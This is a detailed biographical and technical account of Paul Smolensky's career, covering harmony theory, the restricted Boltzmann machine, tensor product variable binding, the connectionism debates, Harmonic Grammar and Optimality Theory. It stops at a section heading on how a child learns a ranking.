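# Paul Smolensky: A Professional Biography

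## From lattice physics to neural networks at San Diego, to 1986

Paul Smolensky (born 1955) is a cognitive scientist who studies how networks of simple, neuron-like units can carry out the structured computation found in language and reasoning. He proposed the two-layer network now known as the restricted Boltzmann machine, worked out a way to encode symbolic structures as vectors, and helped create two theories of grammar, Harmonic Grammar and Optimality Theory. He is a partner researcher at Microsoft and spends part of each year as a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

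### A thesis in lattice physics

Smolensky earned a BA in physics at Harvard and a PhD in mathematical physics at Indiana University, according to his Microsoft staff profile. Academic Tree, an online genealogy of researchers, dates the PhD to 1981 and lists Donald Weingarten as his supervisor.

The dissertation, *Lattice Renormalization of φ⁴ Theory* (1981), concerns one of the simplest quantum fields that interact with themselves. The field assigns a number, φ, to every point of space and time, and its self-interaction depends on the fourth power of φ. The strength of that interaction as written in the equations is called the "bare" coupling. The strength an experiment would measure, the renormalized coupling, is different because it includes the effect of all the field's fluctuations. Physicists suspected that in four dimensions the renormalized coupling might always be zero, which would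 mean that the theory's particles do not interact at all. This mattered because the standard account of how particles acquire mass relies on a field with a φ⁴ term.

Smolensky attacked it numerically, replacing continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid on which every possible configuration of the field has a definite probability. He used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer generates a long run of random configurations with the right frequencies and averages over them to estimate integrals that nobody can do by hand. The probability of a value at one site splits into a factor that depends on that site alone and a factor that also involves its neighbours. For the first factor he used a heat bath step, which draws a new value directly from a known distribution. For the second he used a Metropolis step, which proposes a change and accepts or rejects it at random according to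 how much it raises or lowers the probability.

His grids had 3, 4, 6 and 10 points on a side, so between 81 and 10,000 sites. He kept the physical size of the grid and the correlation length (the distance over which fluctuations at different points stay related) fixed. As the number of sites grew, the renormalized coupling fell towards zero for every bare coupling he tried, and he found no evidence that it could stay above zero on an infinitely fine grid. Even the finest grid was coarse, and a trend over four grids is not a proof. As the bare coupling goes to infinity, the theory becomes the Ising model, a grid of two-valued "spins". Independent computations on that model agreed with his results at large coupling.

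### Units, weights and symbols

Within about a year Smolensky was working on psychology, with a different kind of large interacting system, the neural network. Each unit in a neural network has a number called its activation, and each connection between units has a weight. An active unit raises another unit's activation through a positive weight and lowers it through a negative one. Each unit repeatedly sums its inputs and adjusts its activation accordingly. The activation vector is the list of all the activations at one moment, and a computation is the path this vector takes from an input to a settled state. The network's knowledge is in its weights, and it learns by changing them.

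Connectionism is the view that human cognition works this way. Its main rival in the early 1980s was the symbolic view, set out in Allen Newell's 1980 manifesto, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, much as a computer program manipulates expressions. Logic, algebra and grammar all seem to support the symbolic view, since rules over symbols describe them so well.

The connectionists' best evidence came from tasks in which many weak clues must be weighed together. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that made the approach famous, printed a word in which ink blots made every letter ambiguous. Readers can still identify the word because only one combination of letters fits. Each letter is identified with the help of the others, so reading them one at a time would fail in any order. A second argument in the same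 book concerned speed. Neurons are slow, and a serial program for recognizing even a single word needs far more steps than a brain could complete in the time. These arguments were compatible with conscious thought running in sequence over seconds and minutes. The connectionists claimed that symbolic descriptions approximate something finer-grained, as the chemistry of atoms approximates the physics inside them.

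### The San Diego group

David Rumelhart, a mathematical psychologist, had been on the faculty of the University of California, San Diego since 1967, according to the Cognitive Science Society's *David E. Rumelhart Prize*. He had built symbolic models of memory before he turned to networks. James McClelland joined the department in 1974, and Geoffrey Hinton came as a postdoctoral fellow at the end of the decade. In December 1981, by Rumelhart and McClelland's account, the three decided to write a book on network models, and in January 1982 they started a discussion group that met twice a week. The group was named the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) research group, after the phrase they coined for their models. They expected the book to take six months, but it took four years.

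McClelland recalled in *Remembering David E. Rumelhart (1942-2011)* that Smolensky was one of four people who laid out the framework in those first six months, although that 1985 preface does not list him among the three founders. McClelland's account puts Smolensky in San Diego by the first half of 1982. A National Institute of Mental Health grant paid for his postdoctoral fellowship, and he also held a Sloan fellowship. He later became a research professor there.

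Hinton, the project's first organizer, left for Carnegie Mellon University after six months and gave up that role to work with Terrence Sejnowski on a network they called the Boltzmann machine. McClelland went to MIT and then to Carnegie Mellon. He wrote on speech perception and memory, drafted the introductory chapter and edited the volumes with Rumelhart. Rumelhart stayed and developed back-propagation, which trains networks with several layers by passing output errors backwards to adjust the weights. He, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in the volumes.

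Smolensky wrote or co-wrote three chapters. One, with Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton, covers sequential thought and schemata, the packets of general knowledge that psychologists use to explain how people fill in what a story leaves out. Another, which he wrote alone, discusses the neural and conceptual interpretations of network models. The third presents harmony theory, his main work of the period. By the time he circulated it as a preprint in February 1986, he had moved to the computer science department of the University of Colorado at Boulder.

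### Harmony theory

Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, pictured an abyss with sensory processing at the bottom and explicit logical reasoning at the top. Symbolic theorists were working down from logic, but he proposed working up from perception. He treated most of thought as a single perceptual task, completion, which means filling in the missing features of a situation from the ones given. Examples include recognizing a half-hidden word and inferring a disease from a patient's symptoms.

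An example he took from Roger Schank shows why he wanted small pieces of knowledge. A diner in a good restaurant gets a headache and asks the waitress for an aspirin. The diner has never done this before, and neither a stored "restaurant script" nor a stored "headache script" contains the plan. Smolensky suggested that memory holds fragments, which he called knowledge atoms, rather than whole scripts, and that these fragments become active in whatever combination fits the occasion.

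His network has two layers. Each unit in the lower layer stands for a feature of the situation and takes the value +1 (present) or −1 (absent). Each unit in the upper layer is a knowledge atom, either on (1) or off (0). An atom has a knowledge vector k, which lists the value it favours for every feature: +1, −1, or 0 where the atom has no connection. It also has a strength σ, greater for patterns that turn up more often. Connections run only between the layers, never within one. Write r for the feature values and a for an atom's activation. The Harmony of the whole state is then a sum over the atoms:

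H = Σ σ · a · [ (r · k) / |k| − κ ]

Here r · k is the number of features that match the atom's pattern minus the number that clash with it, |k| is the number of features the atom connects to, and κ is a threshold between −1 and 1. An atom that is off contributes nothing, and one that is on raises the Harmony only if more than a fraction (1 + κ)/2 of its features match.

For example, an atom with k = (+1, −1, 0), strength 1 and κ = 0.5 needs more than three quarters of its connected features to match. It connects to only two, so both must match. If the features are (+1, −1, +1), r · k is 2, the average match is 1, and switching the atom on gives a Harmony of 0.5. If the features are (+1, +1, +1), one connected feature matches and the other clashes, so the average match is 0 and the Harmony is −0.5.

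Each unit, including the atom, switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on Harmony. If I is the Harmony with the unit on minus the Harmony with it off, the unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−I/T)), where T is a "computational temperature". At T = 0.25, the atom in the example switches on with probability 0.88 when the features match and 0.12 when they do not. At T = 4, the probabilities are 0.53 and 0.47, both close to even odds.

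Feature units follow the same rule, which is how the network fills in missing features. Suppose the atom is on and the second feature is unknown. Setting that feature to −1 yields one more unit of Harmony than setting it to +1, so at T = 0.25 it takes the value −1 about 98% of the time. The third feature has no connection to the atom, so it keeps flipping at random.

If the units keep updating at a fixed temperature, the network eventually visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(H/T). Smolensky justified the exponential by noting that when two networks have no connections between them, their Harmonies add, while the probabilities of independent events multiply. The only continuous functions that turn addition into multiplication are exponentials. He then derived the same form from a principle about guessing, which is to choose the probability distribution that fits the observed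 frequencies and assumes the least beyond them. For example, if one knows only that a feature is present 80% of the time, a second feature should get even odds whether or not the first is present, so the four combinations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

To find the single best completion, the network starts at a high temperature, T, and gradually lowers it. At first, units flip almost at random, which lets the network escape from poor partial answers. As T falls, smaller differences in Harmony begin to affect the units, and the network settles into one state. A theorem by Stuart and Donald Geman guarantees that this state has maximum Harmony if T falls no faster than a constant divided by the logarithm of the time elapsed. Smolensky named the machine harmonium.

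The network learns the strengths from experience. An atom gains a little strength when its pattern appears while the network receives input from its surroundings, and loses a little when its pattern appears while the network runs freely with no input. The strengths stop changing when each pattern is as common in the free-running network as in the world. Smolensky proved that this procedure converges, but only where the surroundings fix the value of every feature and the set of atom patterns is given in advance. He sketched how the process would work for features whose meaning the network must develop, but had no theorem for that case.

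### Physics without rules

His main test, which he worked on with Mary Riley and Peter DeMarzo, was a textbook problem about a battery and two resistors in series. The network had to determine how the current and the voltage across each resistor change when the second resistor's resistance increases. It had 14 feature units, two for each of seven circuit quantities, and 65 atoms, one for every combination of changes that Ohm's law and the other circuit equations allow. When cooled from T = 4 to T = 0.25, it reached the correct answer on 28 of 30 runs: total resistance and the voltage across the second resistor rise, while the current and the voltage across the first resistor fall.

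The order in which the network reached its answers is more striking than its score. Averaged over the runs, the total resistance settled first, then the current, then the two voltages, which is also the order in which a student reasons through the equations step by step. Yet the program contained no steps and no rules for chaining them. The quantities closest to the given facts settled earliest and then acted as further givens. Smolensky saw this as a small working example of his general thesis that rules can describe what a system does without being part of its machinery. Given a contradictory question, the network settled on the answer that broke the fewest laws, whereas a strict logical system could have derived any conclusion.

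The demonstration was narrow, however. The modellers wrote the 65 atoms directly from the circuit equations and gave them equal strength, so the network learned nothing. It handled only one circuit, and Smolensky reported no comparison with human solvers. He also proposed that practice turns novices into experts by letting a network satisfy more constraints in a single cooling, but this had not been simulated.

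Most of the mathematics came from statistical physics. Harmony is energy with the sign reversed, and the exponential law is the one that Boltzmann and Gibbs used for matter in contact with heat. The random search adapts a method that Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953. In matter, specific heat peaks at a change of phase such as freezing. Smolensky computed the specific heat of the circuit network and found a peak just when the total resistance and the current settled. He also used the emergence of thermodynamics from the statistics of very many particles as a model of how symbolic descriptions might emerge from very many atoms of knowledge. He was cautious about this comparison because a schema contains far fewer atoms than the 10²³ particles in a lump of matter.

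Smolensky stated one link between this work and his dissertation. In a proof that random updating converges to the right probabilities, he cited the dissertation for the case in which the variables update in a fixed order. Other links are easy to infer. The appendix to the chapter describes a heat bath process, the technique he had used on the grid, and the two-valued units resemble the spins of the Ising model. In his acknowledgments, he instead traced the work to ideas about cognition that he had learned from Rumelhart, Hinton and Douglas Hofstadter and wanted to make formal.

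### Hopfield, Hinton and the restricted Boltzmann machine

Others were also applying ideas from physics to networks in these years. In 1982, John Hopfield showed that a network of neuron-like units can have an "energy" that falls as the units update, so the network settles into stable states. In *The Mathematical Role of Self-Consistency In Parallel Computation* (1984), Smolensky wrote that he had developed his approach independently of the work on neural nets. He thought "energy" lacked a clear meaning in computation and proposed that, with its sign reversed, it measures how consistent a state is with itself and with past experience. His formula was the negative of Hopfield's for a network with connections only between two layers.

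Hinton and Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine is even closer to harmonium. Its units also take random values at a temperature that falls, but any unit may connect to any other. Smolensky described the two projects, along with the Gemans' work on restoring images, as independent in origin and in close contact afterwards, which fits his thanks to Hinton. Harmonium is a Boltzmann machine without connections inside a layer, hence the later name *restricted* Boltzmann machine. Smolensky accepted this restriction deliberately. It requires extra upper units, but all the units in one layer can update at once, and he hoped that a simpler network would be easier to understand. He worried that networks with arbitrary connections might solve problems in ways no theorist could follow.

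The restriction later proved useful, more for speed than for clarity. Training a Boltzmann machine was slow because the free-running phase had to reach equilibrium. In 2002 Hinton published a shortcut, contrastive divergence, which starts the free run from a real example and stops after as little as one pass up and down between the layers. Each pass is fast because all the units in a layer update at once. Hinton's method also adjusted every weight separately, whereas Smolensky's procedure had tuned one strength for each fixed pattern. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues stacked these networks, training each on the activity of the one below, and used the stack as a starting point for deep networks that had been hard to train. This was a standard way to begin for several years, until better methods and more data let researchers train deep networks by back-propagation from the start.

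## Boulder: putting symbolic structure into vectors, 1986 to 1990

By February 1986 Smolensky had moved to Boulder, where he also belonged to the university's Institute of Cognitive Science. The networks of harmony theory could fill in the missing features of a situation, but he still had no general way to represent an arrangement of parts, such as a sentence in which one noun is the subject and another the object. Over the next four years he worked out what symbols could be if the mind is a network, and then how a network could represent them.

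### The subsymbolic level

Smolensky set out his general position in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints major articles together with their critics, published it with more than thirty commentaries.

He began with the difference between novices and experts. A novice in physics recalls a rule, applies it, and moves to the next one, while an expert often just sees the answer. Smolensky assigned the novice's behaviour to a "conscious rule interpreter" and the expert's to an "intuitive processor", which he thought also handled perception, fluent speech and practised movement. Cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that the intuitive processor follows rules too, only unconsciously, and that its symbols stand for the same concepts people use when they talk about the task. Smolensky rejected that assumption. His reasons for trying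 something else were that programs built on it were brittle, that experts' knowledge was hard to write down as rules, and that the approach had revealed almost nothing about how the brain represents knowledge. He did not claim that these problems refuted the symbolic view.

In his alternative, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. A single unit stands for something finer than any ordinary word. In a network that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained to form English past tenses, for instance, the verb "go" is a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky called the activities of such units subsymbols and placed them at a "subconceptual" level, below concepts but above neurons. He did not regard these networks as models of the brain, since their units, unlike neurons, have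 no positions in space and do not send several kinds of signal.

Smolensky's central hypothesis was that no "complete, formal, and precise" account of intuition is feasible at the level of concepts. He proposed that exact laws hold only for activations and weights, and that descriptions in terms of concepts and rules approximate those laws.

A network he had built with Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton shows what he had in mind. They asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as whether the room has a window or contains a toilet, and set the network's weights from the statistics of the answers. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network inferred a coffee cup but no fireplace. It had no unit for "kitchen" or "bathroom", but the typical bathroom was a peak of Harmony, and a bathroom without a bathtub scored distinctly lower. A psychologist could say that the network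 has a bathroom schema and predict its behaviour fairly well, although nobody had stored one in it.

Smolensky compared the relation between rules and networks to the relation between Newtonian and quantum physics. His circuit network is certain to obey Ohm's law only when given a well-posed problem and unlimited time. Newton's laws are likewise very accurate for large, slow bodies and fail elsewhere. He meant the comparison as a compliment to symbolic theories, since physicists could not do without Newtonian explanations. He wanted connectionists to work out when the symbolic approximation holds and why. He expected the approximation to improve as networks gain units, have longer to settle, and store patterns that overlap less.

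### Critics from both sides

In a commentary on Smolensky's article, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued that he had to accept one of two conclusions. If the parts of a thought help to explain what the network does next, then the network is running a symbol system and connectionism only describes how that system is implemented. If they do not, then symbolic theories predict the right outputs but their explanations are fictions. The philosopher Stephen Stich was willing to accept the second conclusion. He compared symbols to caloric, a fluid that physicists once identified with heat and later abandoned.

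Smolensky replied that there is a third possibility, which he called refinement. When a computer runs a program, the hardware guarantees that the program describes the computation exactly. Newton's laws are not exact in this way, but quantum theory explains why they work where they do. He answered Stich that thermodynamics survived when physicists abandoned caloric. His reply shows that a middle position is coherent, but not that it is true of the mind. Physicists can derive Newton's laws as a limiting case, whereas Smolensky had a comparable derivation only for very small models. He also said it was "far from clear" whether networks were powerful enough for high-level thought.

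Other commentators pointed out what the networks of the time could not do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, noted that the room network dealt only with the properties of a single room, so it could not recognize a butler's pantry, which is defined by its position between kitchen and dining room. The linguist Alan Prince, who later collaborated with Smolensky, and the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the past-tense network. It recorded the order of sounds with features that combine each sound with its neighbours, so it gave the same code to *albal* and *albalbal*, two words of the Australian language Oykangand.

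Smolensky thought it premature for Prince and Pinker to condemn the whole approach based on one early model. He largely accepted McCarthy's complaint and said the remedy was to bind each participant in a relation to its slot. He was already working on a general method for doing that.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from systematicity, their term for the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". The symbolic view explains this by treating a thought as something like a sentence in the head. Both thoughts have the same parts and the same form, so a mind that can assemble one can also assemble the other.

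A network with one unit for each thought has no such parts. Its designer could include a unit for "John loves Mary" and leave out the one for "Mary loves John", and nothing in the theory would make that odd. Separate units for John, Mary and loving do not help, because the same three are active whoever loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists could either do without structured representations and leave systematicity unexplained, or build structured representations and the processes that act on them, and so end up with a symbol system running on unusual hardware.

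Smolensky knew the argument before it appeared in print. Pylyshyn had debated connectionism at the Cognitive Science Society's 1984 meeting, where he suggested that subtracting "cup without coffee" from "cup with coffee" leaves a network's representation of coffee. Smolensky used this suggestion in his 1988 article. If units stand for features, the subtraction leaves hot liquid, burnt odour, brown liquid touching porcelain and so on. This is a pattern for coffee, so the larger pattern does have parts. But it represents coffee in a cup, and starting with coffee in a can or on a tree would leave a different pattern. He concluded that the internal structure of a network's symbols varies with context, and that the resemblance among the coffee patterns serves roughly the same function as an identical symbol in a symbolic theory.

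That answer covered the parts but not their arrangement, so it gave no method for recording who loves whom. He credited conversations with Fodor, Pylyshyn and the philosopher Georges Rey with pushing him to find one. He presented his method at a conference before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper came out, in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987).

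### The tensor product

Smolensky (1990) gave the full account in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. It treats any structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved one. Each filler and role has its own activation vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, using one unit for every pair. The resulting grid of products is the tensor product of the two vectors. The network represents the whole structure by adding together the grids for all the bindings.

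Let A = (1, 2) stand for John and B = (3, 1) for Mary, and let (1, 0) stand for the role of lover and (0, 1) for the role of loved one. If we leave out the verb, AB represents "John loves Mary" and BA represents "Mary loves John".

- Binding A to the lover role gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0).
- Binding B to the loved-one role gives a grid with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1).
- Adding the two gives AB, with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1).
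- The same steps with the fillers exchanged give BA, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2).

Adding the vectors for A and B without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences, so the result would not distinguish them.

The network identifies the lover by multiplying each row of AB by the lover's role vector, number by number, and adding the products. The row (1, 3) gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, and the row (2, 1) gives 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for John.

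These roles make the example easy to read because the left column of the grid holds A and the right column holds B. Most earlier networks stored structure this way, with a separate pool of units for each position. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven such pools for seven neighbouring letters. Smolensky's method is new in that it also allows roles spread over several units. If the lover role is (2, 1) and the loved-one role is (1, 1), "John loves Mary" becomes the grid with rows (5, 4) and (5, 3). No row or column matches A or B, and every unit helps to represent both people.

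The network can still recover both fillers exactly. It does this by using a multiplier that gives 1 with the chosen role and 0 with the other, since multiplying by the role vector itself no longer works when the roles overlap, as (2, 1) and (1, 1) do. For the lover, the multiplier is (1, −1), which turns the two rows into 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, or John. For the loved one, it is (−1, 2), which gives (3, 1), or Mary. Every role has such a multiplier if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many role units as roles. With three roles on two units, the answers start to include parts of the wrong fillers. Smolensky considered it a virtue that these errors increase gradually as a structure becomes too large for its network.

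Storing several structures in one place has a further limit. If a network adds the code for the string AX to the code for BY, the total is the same as for BX plus AY, whatever vectors it uses. One can tell from the total that A and B came first and X and Y second, but not which went with which.

The network can represent structures inside structures, but each level of nesting requires many more units. In "Sue thinks that John loves Mary", the inner sentence is itself a filler, so the network multiplies that sentence's whole grid by another role vector. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, a simple binding takes 1,000 units, one level of nesting takes 10,000, and two levels take 100,000.

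The analysis also explained the problem with *albal*. Smolensky showed that the past-tense network defined roles by a symbol's neighbors, such as "comes between *a* and *b*", rather than by its position, such as "comes second". The strings *albal* and *albalbal* differ in length but contain the same set of fillers in neighbor-based roles. Positional roles distinguish them. The fault that Prince and Pinker had found therefore came from that network's choice of roles, not from a limit on networks in general.

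Smolensky also had to defend the project against connectionists who thought that a network with a good enough learning rule would discover its own way to represent sentences, so theorists didn't need to design one. He answered that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for this, and that even if they succeeded, someone would still have to explain what the network had learned. Decades later, he and his colleagues looked for tensor products inside trained networks.

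### Do the parts do any work?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). When a symbol system holds the sentence "John loves Mary", it also holds the symbol for John as a physical part, and that symbol can have effects. In a tensor product, the vector for John need not be present anywhere. The network holds only the summed grid, as in the example with rows (5, 4) and (5, 3), and only the activities in that grid have effects. A mathematician can analyse the grid into A and B, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that parts which exist only in the analysis cannot explain what a mind does, and that it would be a miracle if the network nevertheless behaved as those parts required.

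Smolensky answered at length in a 1995 chapter, *Constituent Structure and Explanation in an Integrated Connectionist/Symbolic Cognitive Architecture*. He agreed that the activities and weights are the only causes, but denied that this leaves the parts with nothing to explain. The grid above can illustrate his point. A fixed set of connections can turn each row (x, y) into (3y − x, y). Applied to (5, 4) and (5, 3), it gives (7, 4) and (4, 3), which is the code for "Mary loves John" in the same roles. The same connections work for any other pair of fillers. The network never extracts John or Mary, but explaining why the connections work for every pair requires saying that they exchange the two roles and leave the fillers unchanged.

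Smolensky had the stronger argument on this point. A network can respond to the structure of a thought without containing its parts as separate objects, and its ability to do so is not mysterious. This also weakens the choice that Fodor and Pylyshyn had offered in 1988, because the network represents structure without following the steps of a symbolic program. The charge that the network merely implements a symbol system still has some force. In this example the symbolic description gives the result exactly, not approximately as in the comparison with Newton, and a critic can say that what matters about a symbol system is which results it produces.

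Fodor and McLaughlin had a second objection, which has held up better. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "Mary loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves Mary", but nothing in connectionism prevents him from wiring one that represents only the first. Tensor products therefore allow systematic thought but don't guarantee it unless one adds that every filler can go into every role. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later argued that the symbolic view has the same gap, since a programmer can write a grammar that produces "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

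## Optimality Theory and the Johns Hopkins years, 1988 to 2015

Smolensky could use tensor products to store a sentence in a network, but this did not determine whether the sentence was grammatical. He took up that problem with the linguists Géraldine Legendre and Alan Prince, and grammar has been at the centre of his work since about 1990.

### Harmonic Grammar

Legendre, a specialist in French syntax, had joined Boulder's linguistics department after a doctorate at San Diego. She, Smolensky and Yoshiro Miyata, another researcher at Boulder, proposed that Harmony could measure how well formed a sentence is. *Harmonic Grammar* (Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, 1990) derived the theory from the Harmony formula and the tensor product, both of which Smolensky had already used.

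In any network, Harmony is a sum over pairs of connected units, in which each pair contributes the product of its two activations and the weight between them. In a tensor product representation, the activation vector is itself a sum of vectors, one for each part of the sentence. Substituting this sum into the formula for Harmony works like expanding (x + y)² into x² + y² + 2xy, and gives one number for each part and one for each pair of parts. A linguist can therefore work with these numbers and ignore the individual units.

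Each number acts as a soft rule. No well-formed sentence may violate a traditional rule of grammar, whereas breaking a soft rule only lowers the sentence's Harmony by a fixed amount. The function 1/(1 + exp(−H)) then converts the total Harmony, H, into a degree of acceptability.

The three applied the theory to French verbs that take no object. The subjects of some of these verbs, such as *arriver* (arrive), behave in certain ways like objects, while those of others, such as *travailler* (work), do not. Linguists have several tests for distinguishing the two classes, but the tests often disagree, and their results also depend on the verb's meaning. The network learned the strengths of its soft rules from speakers' judgements, and its output was then correct for all but two of 760 sentence types. Legendre and colleagues knew of no symbolic account that covered the data so well.

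Since the network had learned its numbers from the data, the score measures how well the theory fits rather than how well it predicts new cases. Their partial answer was that the count of adjustable numbers grows roughly as the square of the number of fillers, while the count of possible structures grows as the number of fillers raised to the power of the number of roles. A good fit is therefore harder to get by luck when the structures have many parts.

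### The partnership with Alan Prince

Prince was a leading scholar of phonology, the study of the sound patterns of language, and with Steven Pinker he had attacked the past-tense network. He and Smolensky met in 1988 for what was supposed to be a confrontation, but according to the Cognitive Science Society, they found that they shared a respect for formal analysis. They presented their theory at a phonology conference in Tucson in 1991 and circulated a book-length manuscript in 1993, *Optimality Theory: Constraint Interaction in Generative Grammar*, which Blackwell published in 2004.

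Optimality Theory (OT) starts from the fact that the requirements of a language conflict. Prince and Smolensky gave an example in *Optimality* (1997), an article in *Science*. English has one constraint against meaningless words and another against sentences without subjects. The second takes priority, so English speakers say "it rains", even though "it" has no meaning. Italian has the same two constraints in the opposite order, so Italians say just *piove*, "rains".

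The theory extends this to all of grammar. A speaker has a stored form of each word, called the input, and every conceivable pronunciation of it is a candidate. All languages have the same constraints, any of which can be broken, and differ only in how they rank them. One candidate beats another if it does better on the highest-ranked constraint that distinguishes the two, and the grammatical form is the candidate that beats all the rest.

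Take the input /tat/, three candidates and three constraints. A cross marks a violation.

| Candidate | No final consonant | No deletion | No insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| tat | × | | |
| ta | | × | |
| tata | | | × |

*Tat* keeps the input intact but ends in a consonant. *Ta* drops that consonant, and *tata* adds a vowel after it. If a language ranks the constraints in the order "no final consonant", "no insertion", "no deletion", the first eliminates *tat*, the second eliminates *tata*, and *ta* wins. Because each candidate breaks exactly one constraint, the winner is always the one that breaks the lowest-ranked constraint. If "no insertion" is at the bottom, speakers say *tata*, and if "no final consonant" is at the bottom, they say *tat*. The three constraints have six possible orders but produce only three languages, since the order of the top two makes no difference here.

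The constraint on final consonants concerns only the shape of the output. Prince and Smolensky called such constraints structural, and those against deletion and insertion faithfulness constraints, because these require the output to match the input. Both types apply in French. The stored form of the word for "small" is /petit/, but speakers drop the last *t* in *petit chien* ("little dog"), where it would close a syllable. They pronounce it in *petit œuf* ("little egg"), where it can begin the next syllable, so dropping it would not remove a syllable-final consonant.

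### Ranks instead of weights

OT differs from Harmonic Grammar mainly in strictly ranking constraints instead of giving them numerical weights. Suppose that a Harmonic Grammar gives the constraint against final consonants a weight of 3 and the one against deletion a weight of 2, and leave insertion aside. For /tat/, keeping the final consonant carries a penalty of 3 and dropping it a penalty of 2, so *ta* wins. For /tast/, keeping both consonants still carries a penalty of only 3, because the syllable ends in a consonant only once, but removing both carries a penalty of 4, so *tast* wins. Two violations of the weaker constraint have outweighed one of the stronger. Speakers of this language would drop a single final consonant but keep a pair, which would be odd. Strict ranking makes this pattern impossible. If the constraint against final consonants ranks higher, speakers drop all the final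 consonants, even if there are ten.

Prince and Smolensky adopted ranking because many sets of weights produce languages that do not seem possible for humans, and ranking excludes a large number of them. Weights can have the same effect as a ranking if they are far enough apart. For example, weights of 100, 10 and 1 behave like a strict order as long as no candidate breaks any constraint more than nine times.

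In *Science*, Prince and Smolensky applied Smolensky's earlier comparison with thermodynamics to OT, with networks in the place of molecules. Some features of OT follow from the way a network maximizes Harmony. A network's constraints conflict and can be broken, and the best overall compromise wins. But Prince and Smolensky acknowledged that nothing known about networks explained why ranking should be strict or why all languages should share the same constraints, the two claims that set OT apart from Harmonic Grammar. Smolensky had aimed since 1988 to derive symbolic theories from networks, and he had only partly done so for OT.

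### Why phonologists adopted it

Since the 1960s most phonologists had followed Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle, who described pronunciation as a series of rules that change the stored form step by step. One weakness of this approach was that it didn't explain why separate rules often seem to serve one purpose. A language might have a rule that deletes final consonants in some words and another that adds a vowel after them in others. Both rules prevent syllables from ending in a consonant, but neither includes that restriction, so their common effect is a coincidence under the theory. OT states the restriction once, as a constraint, and the rest of the ranking determines whether speakers delete the consonant or add a vowel.

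OT also turned each analysis of one language into a prediction about others. If the constraints are universal, every ordering of them should produce a possible human language, and patterns that no ordering produces should not occur in any language. Linguists could check this against surveys of real languages, and Prince and Smolensky reported a close match for syllable structure.

*On the rapid expansion of optimality theory*, a historical study, places more weight on circumstances. Earlier theories of grammar based only on constraints had not had the same success. The study attributes the difference largely to Prince and Smolensky's efforts to publicize their work, a sense among some American phonologists that their field had stagnated, and the arrival of the internet. An online archive at Rutgers, Prince's university, let linguists read new papers long before journals printed them. These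 explanations are compatible with the intellectual ones, since better publicity may explain why OT spread so quickly, but the theory also gave its new readers a great deal of work to do. OT was less successful in syntax than in phonology.

### Opacity and the return of weights

A serious objection to OT concerns opacity, where a sound pattern depends on a stage that is no longer visible in the pronunciation. In Quebec French, *t* becomes *ts* before the vowel *i*. Speakers can also drop that vowel and pronounce *typique* roughly as *tspik*. The *ts* remains although the *i* that caused it is gone. A theory with ordered rules explains this easily, because the first rule changes *t* to *ts* and a later one removes the vowel.

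Standard OT has no such intermediate stage. It compares *tspik* directly with *tpik*. Both have lost the vowel, so the constraint against *t* before *i* applies to neither. *Tspik* has also changed its first consonant, which breaks a faithfulness constraint for no benefit. *Tpik* should therefore win under any ranking of these constraints.

Supporters of OT have proposed several repairs. John McCarthy, a close collaborator of Prince's, suggested that the winner may have to resemble a particular losing candidate, in this case one that still contains the vowel. He later proposed that candidates should be chains of small changes instead of single forms. Others run several OT grammars in sequence, each working on the output of the one before. These repairs can handle many opaque patterns, but they restore some version of the hidden stage, which supports much of the critics' argument. Some phonologists,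 including William Idsardi and Bert Vaux, continued to defend rules.

Critics also asked how a speaker could compare infinitely many candidates in the time it takes to say a word. Smolensky replied in *Parallel Distributed Symbol Processing* (2011) that OT describes which form is correct, not the steps the mind takes to find it. In his network models, the only complete symbolic candidate that appears is the final output. His student Bruce Tesar had already shown that when each constraint depends only on neighbouring parts of a word, a program can build the best form piece by piece without listing the others.

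In the 2000s, linguists including Joe Pater returned to weighted constraints. Weights suit cases where several small faults add up, and existing statistical methods can learn them. Pater argued that they also allow fewer strange languages than the early objection suggested, if linguists choose the constraints well. In the /tast/ example, if the constraint penalizes every final consonant instead of every closed syllable, *tast* has a penalty of 6 and *ta* has a penalty of 4, so speakers drop both consonants and the oddity disappears.

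Weights can also describe speakers whose pronunciation varies. In maximum entropy grammars, the probability of a candidate is proportional to exp(H), the same law that Smolensky had derived for harmonium in 1986. With the original penalties of 3 and 4, a speaker would say *tast* about 2.7 times as often as *ta*. Linguists thus came to use Harmonic Grammar, the theory that OT had replaced, as a working alternative to OT, often without referring to neural networks.

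### How a child could learn a ranking

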